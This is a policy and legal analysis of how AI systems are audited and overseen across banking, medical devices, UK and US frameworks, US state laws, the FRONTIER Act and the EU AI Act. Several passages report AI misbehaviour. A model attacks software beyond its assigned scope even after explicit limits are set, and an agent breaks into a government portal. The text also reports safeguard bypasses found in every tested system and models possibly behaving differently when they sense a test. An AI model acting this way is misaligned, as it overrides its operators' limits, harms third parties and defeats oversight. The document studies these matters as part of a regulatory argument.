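Bank supervisors leave more of the checking to the banks themselves. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep an inventory of their models, such as those that score loan applicants, and to have people outside the development team validate them. The agencies also told banks to compare each model's predictions with what later happened. They expected banks to take the same care with models bought from vendors, even when the vendor kept the workings secret. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published similar principles in 2023.

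A bank does not usually need a supervisor's approval before it uses a new credit model. Supervisors look at whether the bank's own validators are competent, independent and able to stop a bad model. This suits credit, where outcomes arrive steadily and a bank learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted. It would suit the laboratory claim badly, because waiting for outcomes to show how much a model helps with pathogens would be dangerous.

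The UK applies its sector-based approach through five principles, which the government published in a white paper in 2023:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress.

The principles are not law. Regulators interpret them under their existing powers. For example, the medicines regulator would consider a triage assistant that counts as a medical device, and the data protection and equality regulators might both examine a CV-screening tool.

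An auditor can do little with a principle until a regulator turns it into a test. "Fairness" could mean that a CV tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, or that it makes mistakes about them at the same rate, and a tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A regulator with long experience of discrimination cases is probably well placed to choose between them. But no regulator is responsible for frontier models themselves, so under the principles nobody in particular has to examine the laboratory claim.

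### What a management standard certifies

Companies in any sector can follow voluntary standards, and two have become especially prominent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups an organisation's work under four headings: "govern" (who is responsible), "map" (the system's setting and the people it could harm), "measure" (testing and tracking) and "manage" (acting on what the tests find). Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and it issues no certificates.

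ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for companies, and an outside body can certify that a company meets them. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, select controls from an annex or justify leaving them out, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. The certifier reads the company's documents, interviews staff and samples records. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American assessment firm, had certified the company under the standard.

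Such a certificate does not confirm a test result. Suppose the "novices" in the developer's pathogen study were mostly biology students. They could have planned much of the procedure with a search engine, so the model would appear to add little. The certifier could still correctly find that staff planned the study, a manager approved it, the results went to the right committee and everyone followed the written process, and the company would deserve its certificate. The standard does not require the certifier to repeat the study or ask a virologist whether the participants were really novices.

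The certificate is still useful because a company with a working management system is more likely to have kept the records a technical auditor would need later. These records show who took part, what they asked and which version of the model they used.

### Government testing of frontier models

Government institutes come much closer to checking the result itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science ministry, has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards, often before release, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay a launch or fine anyone.

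Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is small for its task. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million, while the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. The memo also says that developers can withdraw from the centre's reviews at any time.

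AISI has published findings directly relevant to claims like the laboratory one. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's first trends report in December 2025, summarised two years of tests. AISI found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. It also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. These findings cover many models, so they neither confirm nor refute one developer's claim about one model, but they give outsiders good reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

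In September 2026, AISI reported on its test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model. It tested Astra before the public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the testers found that Astra attacked software outside the scope of its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Astra still did so occasionally after they rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

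No customer could have established this, because AISI had early access to the model, could compare it with its predecessors, and read transcripts of what it did. The testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the result describes the model's behaviour without that protection. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. AISI's experiment did not test that claim, so AISI's result and OpenAI's claim can both be true.

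AISI considered the main limitation of its testing to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a related note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), conceding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, which at least proves that the model can act that way.

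OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. AISI published its findings on 28 September, according to AISI's website. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but a hospital deciding in the first weeks whether to build on Astra could not have read them. The findings also had no automatic legal consequences.

AISI is unusually open about the weaknesses of its tests. In December 2026 it reported that Astra and a successor had broken into a simulated, hardened company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays the institute's many caveats, including that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error had given the models an easier start than the testers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes the UK's cyber security agency warning that the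 result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Developers would be much easier to check if they reported their own studies this way.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to see powerful models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, explains that the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

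Thirty days is roughly how long an AAL-1 audit takes on Brundage and colleagues' scale, so it could be enough for a useful first look. It is hard to say more because outsiders cannot see the criteria. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a company announces that its model went through the federal review, readers will not know what the reviewers looked for or what would have counted as failing.

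The government also has stronger tools outside the framework. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to Sexton, it did so after a call from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards. He says the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. He argues that the government therefore already has a veto over releases and uses it without a systematic test. Political influence over the testing may also be growing. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House.

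### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
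3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The external auditor is an important addition, but the Accord's signatories did not define independence, set qualifications or a test method, or commit to publishing results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain from a stricter answer. The question is still a good one, because a company could hire an evaluator, agree on easy questions, keep the report private and still do everything the Accord describes.

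The text also requires only that the auditor assess whether "controls" work as intended, which resembles certification to ISO/IEC 42001 more than a test of the laboratory claim. The auditor could measure how dangerous the model is, but might just confirm that the company monitors it for biological dangers.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this looseness, arguing that it lets companies adapt as the technology changes and choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also says that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, grounds to act against a company that breaks them.

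That argument depends on how firm the promises are. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a writer who worked on binding agreements over foreign investment, points to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only about meeting regularly to develop standards. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise when it only stated a belief about what it should do. The Commission would have a better case against a company that announced it had completed an audit when it had not.

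*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. The Accord may last longer, since its signatories suggest that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until the steps are codified, the Accord mainly shows that the largest developers accept outside auditing in principle.

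### The four questions for each arrangement

| Arrangement | What claim must the company state? | By what criterion? | Who checks, and with what access? | What follows if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | The device is safe and effective for its intended use, or equivalent to an older device | Evidence specific to the device; agreed pass marks for planned updates | FDA reviewers, with the company's data and powers of inspection | No authorisation; enforcement if the company sells anyway |
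| Bank model-risk rules | The bank's models are sound for their uses | Supervisors' guidance and the bank's own validation standards | The bank's independent validators; supervisors examine their work | Supervisory criticism, orders to fix the problem, limits on use |
| UK principles | None in general | Five principles, as each regulator interprets them | The existing regulator, with its existing powers | Whatever the sector's law provides |
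| NIST framework | None | The organisation's own tolerance for risk | Anyone the organisation chooses | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system meets the standard | The standard's requirements | A certifier, with documents, interviews and sampled records | No certificate, or loss of it |
| AISI testing | None; AISI chooses what to test | AISI's own methods, partly published | AISI staff, with the access that the developer grants | Discussion with the developer, possibly publication |
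| US review under the June order | None made public | A framework that was unpublished in September 2026 | The federal government, for up to 30 days | No power to block under the order; export controls are separate |
| White House Accord | The company's controls work as intended | None set | An auditor that the company selects, with access that the two agree on | A report to a board committee |

### Existing regulators or a general law

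One argument for relying on sector regulators is their expertise. An FDA reviewer knows how a missed stroke can harm a patient, and a bank examiner has seen credit models fail before. A new AI agency would have to hire such people away from the regulators or learn their fields itself. Existing regulators can also already refuse a licence, inspect premises or impose a fine. They don't have to wait years for a parliament to pass a statute and a standards body to fill in the details, a process in which the EU's high-risk rules are now stuck. Sector regulators are also more flexible, since the FDA could work out change control plans for AI devices without first settling what every other industry should do.

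These are good reasons to keep the regulators, but they apply mostly to products with a defined use. Frontier models have no long-established regulator with existing powers. AISI and its American counterpart have the expertise, but neither has powers to match. Narayan recalls in his speech that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. AISI has nearly the opposite problem, since it has skilled inspectors but no law to enforce.

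In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A general law could make someone responsible for harms that fall between sectors. It could also save a person rejected by a CV tool from having to work out which regulator to approach, and concentrate scarce technical staff in one place. Its main value for auditing would be a power to demand access. Without that power, AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

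The government has not yet taken up the proposal. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He offered AISI's help with evaluation and asked the companies to be transparent, but did not announce a frontier AI bill. On the same day he quoted a letter in which AISI told a parliamentary committee that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

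In September 2024, the Australian government consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. One would have made developers keep records that let third parties assess their compliance, and another would have required conformity assessments. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose instead to rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. The institute agreed in May 2026 to share research and evaluation practice with AISI. The government's decision may not be final, because in September 2026 the prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

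A country could close the gap for frontier models without replacing its sector regulators. It could leave stroke software with the device regulator and pass a short statute that lets a testing institute demand access to the most capable models, publish its findings and delay a release in serious cases. This testing power seems to be the stronger part of the case for a general law, because a broad act on its own could easily reproduce the EU's reliance on self-declaration, while a narrow power to test would let AISI examine the laboratory claim without the developer's consent. The practical objections, Sexton notes, are that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act while developers release models every few months, and that a government with authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety. He would accept either a properly funded federal centre or licensed private auditors,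 as long as review before release is mandatory.

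## Legal texts: US laws and bills that require or license independent AI audits

Since 2025, three US states have passed laws that apply to frontier developers whatever industry uses their models, although the United States is known for regulating AI by sector. These laws sort developers into tiers by the computing power they use and their revenue. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor, and California has begun to regulate the auditors. A bill in Congress would do both and override much of the state law.

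### A shared threshold and duties to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

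Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also creates a channel for reporting safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

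These duties produce claims that can turn out false. A developer that makes the laboratory claim must publish something about how it reached that conclusion, and a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. But neither California nor New York assigns anyone to check the statement. An attorney general would first need a reason to suspect it, such as a whistleblower's report or an incident. The developer also sets its own threshold for how much help is too much.

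### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois SB 315 requires a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to retain an independent third party to audit it annually, starting on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond documentation that developers create themselves. The rest of the law takes effect a year earlier. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

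How much the audit adds depends on what the auditor has to check, and lawyers describe this differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which sounds like testing the models. Latham & Watkins call it a "compliance audit", and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also says that the auditor examines the developer's compliance. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft specifies that the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework. The auditor therefore probably has to check whether the developer did what it promised, and the law does not seem to require a separate test of whether the developer's safety findings are true.

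A compliance audit gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a study of novices before each major release, and then recruits biology students. If the framework requires participants to have no training in biology, the auditor should report a deviation. If it requires only that the company choose "appropriate participants", the same study could pass.

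LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists internal use of models and third-party evaluations among the subjects that a framework must address, so an audit could still reveal that staff were using a version of the model that had not undergone the promised tests, or that an outside evaluation never took place. According to Carahsoft, the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Customers would then have more than the developer's own account, although the redactions could remove the details they most want.

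### California's two kinds of auditor

In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may audit AI. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency, and SB 813 lets them apply for a higher status as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement.

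From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An organisation that only measures whether a model helps novices with pathogens might not have to register under this definition.

Mondaq carries a law firm's account of the independence rules for registered auditors:

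- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

Auditors must also describe each audit's limits in their report and keep their records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accounting firms can be exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

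The bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became weaker as it moved through the legislature. According to the official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later therefore has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

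IVO status fits the laboratory claim better. An applicant must show expertise in assessing AI model risks and choosing the metrics to do so, but does not have to conduct compliance audits. A group that specialises in biological testing could probably qualify. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs over problems such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

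A developer's main legal incentive to hire an IVO is protection in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's having had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law firm thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but says the exact meaning is unclear. A plaintiff might also use the audit against the developer, for instance if it found a fault that the developer then ignored. A developer with a weak model may therefore decide that it is safer not to have an audit.

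### Few standards to audit against

One objection to these laws is that they license auditors before anyone has settled what a model must achieve to pass. Under SB 813, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges the applicant. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted text includes neither the commission nor the standard.

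Without a common standard, two IVOs could examine the same laboratory claim and disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. One might find that the model gives material help if novices using it complete 10% more of the procedure than novices using a search engine, while the other might require 50% more. A developer that knew these thresholds in advance would hire the IVO that requires 50%.

Leaving methods open is reasonable because a test that officials wrote in 2027 could be out of date by 2028, and developers could train their models to pass it. SB 813 instead requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs must also report each year on their standards and methods, so outsiders can at least compare them. The argument for leaving thresholds open is weaker. A state could make the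 public decision of how much help with a pathogen is too much, and still let auditors work out how to measure that help.

### Developers that pay their own auditors

Another objection is that the developer hires and pays the auditor. SB 813 allows payment at "reasonable market rates" and forbids an IVO from accepting payment that depends on the results. It also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free of the developer's control. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

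Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, and puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units developers use to meter the use of their models. An auditor that could not have afforded such an inquiry without the company's help is not fully independent of that company, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

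Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, so payment by the audited company alone cannot disqualify an auditor. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, and another accountant can later show that they ignored one. Leniency is much harder to prove when an AI auditor chose its own benchmarks, so the lack of standards makes payment by the audited company a bigger problem.

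Public funding would end auditors' dependence on developers, but the federal testing centre's small budget suggests that legislatures may not provide enough. A cheaper remedy is for the developer to pay while a public body chooses the auditor, and experiments in other industries give this approach some support.

### The executive order and the November report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

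In the order, Newsom also asked officials and outside experts whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies, whether an independent party should verify the companies' risk assessments, and whether the state should require a "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that he vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

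Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November 2026. The four outside experts were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations include:

- The state should set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow.
- Companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
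- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

CalMatters also reports that the group wants California to license IVOs, to have the power to revoke those licences, and to consider having officials assign auditors to companies. The group wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days state law now allows. State standards and state assignment of auditors would largely meet the two objections above, though the group only asked the state to consider assignment.

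None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise did not include auditing. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, so they would not directly help a woman whose CV a screening tool had wrongly marked down. Members of the group argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will find it easier to test for other harms later.

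### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill has three cumulative tiers and measures money over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish risk assessments and their results when releasing a model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
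| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a framework, register, and have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, as o1-mini's results in coding and mathematics suggest they might, the Under Secretary could not cover those models by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model individually.

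The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor may see all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require it to read sensitive documents on site. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the results. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which could prevent developers from making the vaguest promises.

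The IVO has a harder task, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The process would work as follows.

1. The IVO applies for a licence and submits its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
2. The developer retains the IVO and gives it unredacted access to records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models that only the company's own staff use.
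3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
5. If the IVO decides that an earlier finding no longer holds, it must send a further report within seven days.
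6. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal power could be used to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit might have prevented the government from using export controls against Fable 5 in June, depending on how it justified them.

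The bill is much weaker on less urgent problems. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but none for declining to make a recommended fix. It leaves the Under Secretary to specify when corrective action is compulsory.

#### What counts as acceptable

The IVO's criterion is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

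The definition of catastrophic risk suits the laboratory claim well, because it includes help with a biological weapon but excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. The developer's study addresses that difference through its comparison with a search engine. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings, which might mean repeating the study. No other US law or bill described here comes as close to testing whether such a claim is true.

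Weighing the model's risks against its benefits is difficult. If the study shows that novices do somewhat better with the model, the IVO must estimate how much this raises the chance of an attack that injures or kills more than 50 people, and compare that with everything the model might contribute to medicine, science and business. Virologists cannot estimate those benefits, and the developer's estimate will be optimistic. The test also allows a more useful model to pose more danger. The FDA routinely weighs benefits against risks, but for one medical use at a time and with evidence from patients.

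The bill encourages IVOs to report problems. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. But the bill also weakens the incentive to be careful, because nobody can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would risk liability for a pandemic in return for an audit fee, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

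The requirement that IVOs be independent of "the artificial intelligence industry" is also odd, because their clients would be the largest AI companies. The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how independent the IVOs were.

An IVO would have access similar to an AAL-3 auditor's, but Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 audits not yet feasible. The first IVOs might therefore not know how to examine much of what they had a legal right to see.

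### The four questions for each law

| Law or bill | What claim must the developer state? | By what criterion? | Who checks, and with what access? | What follows if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer's own risk thresholds | Nobody routinely; state authorities can investigate | Civil penalties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same, and that it follows its framework | The developer's framework | An auditor that the developer retains, annually from 2028 | A redacted public report; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
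| AB 1405 (California) | None | The state law that the audit concerns | A registered auditor, if the developer wants an audit | Nothing under this law; auditors can lose their registration |
| SB 813 (California) | None | Benchmarks that the IVO proposes | An IVO, if the developer engages one | No penalty; courts may consider the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | It follows its framework | The framework, subject to federal minimums | An auditor that the developer retains, with broad access | A redacted public report; up to $1 million a day for violations |
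| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Its safeguards are adequate | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed IVO, with unredacted access | Recommended fixes; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, state law. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as measures the bill would preempt. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, so a state could keep its rules for CV-screening tools.

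A single federal regime would spare developers several overlapping audits and give auditors one set of rules to learn. For the largest companies, it would require a deeper check than any state does. But the IVO duty would not apply until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the duty would begin around the middle of 2028 at the earliest. Illinois's audits start in January 2028. Preemption could therefore replace a modest check that had just begun, or was about to begin, with a stronger one still being set up.

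The bill had not become law when Newsom presented California's recommendations, two weeks after the November 2026 elections. His office complained that Washington was leaving AI companies "to police themselves", despite the White House Accord. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in those elections and has pledged to introduce his own AI safety legislation.

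## Legal analysis: one general-purpose model used in several sectors

To classify the frontier model and its three products, we assume that the developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and runs the public chatbot itself. We also assume that two independent companies make the triage assistant and the CV-screening tool, and that all three companies sell in the EU, the US and the UK.

### Four classifications under EU law

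The model's training compute is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. The Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises it through the AI Office.

The products fall under the rules for AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would classify them. The guidelines are not binding. The draft was open for comment until 23 July 2026, and the final version may differ.

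The triage assistant is high-risk because of its use. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft lists systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department, even if they make no formal clinical assessment, and excludes tools that only manage appointments. The assistant is probably also a medical device. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment requires assessment by a notified body because of its risk class, and the European Commission notes that the AI Act builds on the sector's risk classes without changing them. The company therefore follows the device procedure, and the national device authority supervises it.

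The CV tool is high-risk because it screens job applicants. Under the draft, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not change the classification, so the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

The chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Whether it is also high-risk depends on how the developer presents it.

| | Classification | Supervisor if an independent company provides it | Supervisor if the model's developer provides it |
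|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Not applicable | AI Office |
| Triage assistant | High-risk: emergency triage, and probably a medical device | National device authority | National device authority; the AI Office if it is not a device |
| CV tool | High-risk: employment | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| Chatbot | Transparency duties; high-risk if its intended purpose includes a high-risk use | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |

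The last column follows from Article 75. Under the version the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities still supervise products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

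So if the developer bought the CV company, supervision of the tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office, even though the software and the applicants would be the same. Employers using the tool would stay under national supervision. A national authority that suspected the tool of breaking the law could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would do so. Reports of serious incidents would go to the AI Office, which must forward them to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The law does not require the Office to forward them to the country where the rejected applicants live.

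### A chatbot that disclaims medical advice

A provider sets its system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a separate legal category. Relying on the provider's description works well enough for a CV tool, but a provider can describe a chatbot as useful for almost anything.

The draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses. The European Commission adds that an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers explicitly advertise theirs for recruitment. If the developer's terms forbade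 hiring decisions but its website showed a manager ranking ten applicants with the chatbot, the chatbot would be high-risk.

Medical advice is harder to classify. Suppose a user describes chest pain and the chatbot answers that it is probably heartburn, with a disclaimer that it does not give medical advice. Annex III covers emergency triage but not medical advice in general. Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response could be in scope, but a chatbot that discusses heartburn probably is not.

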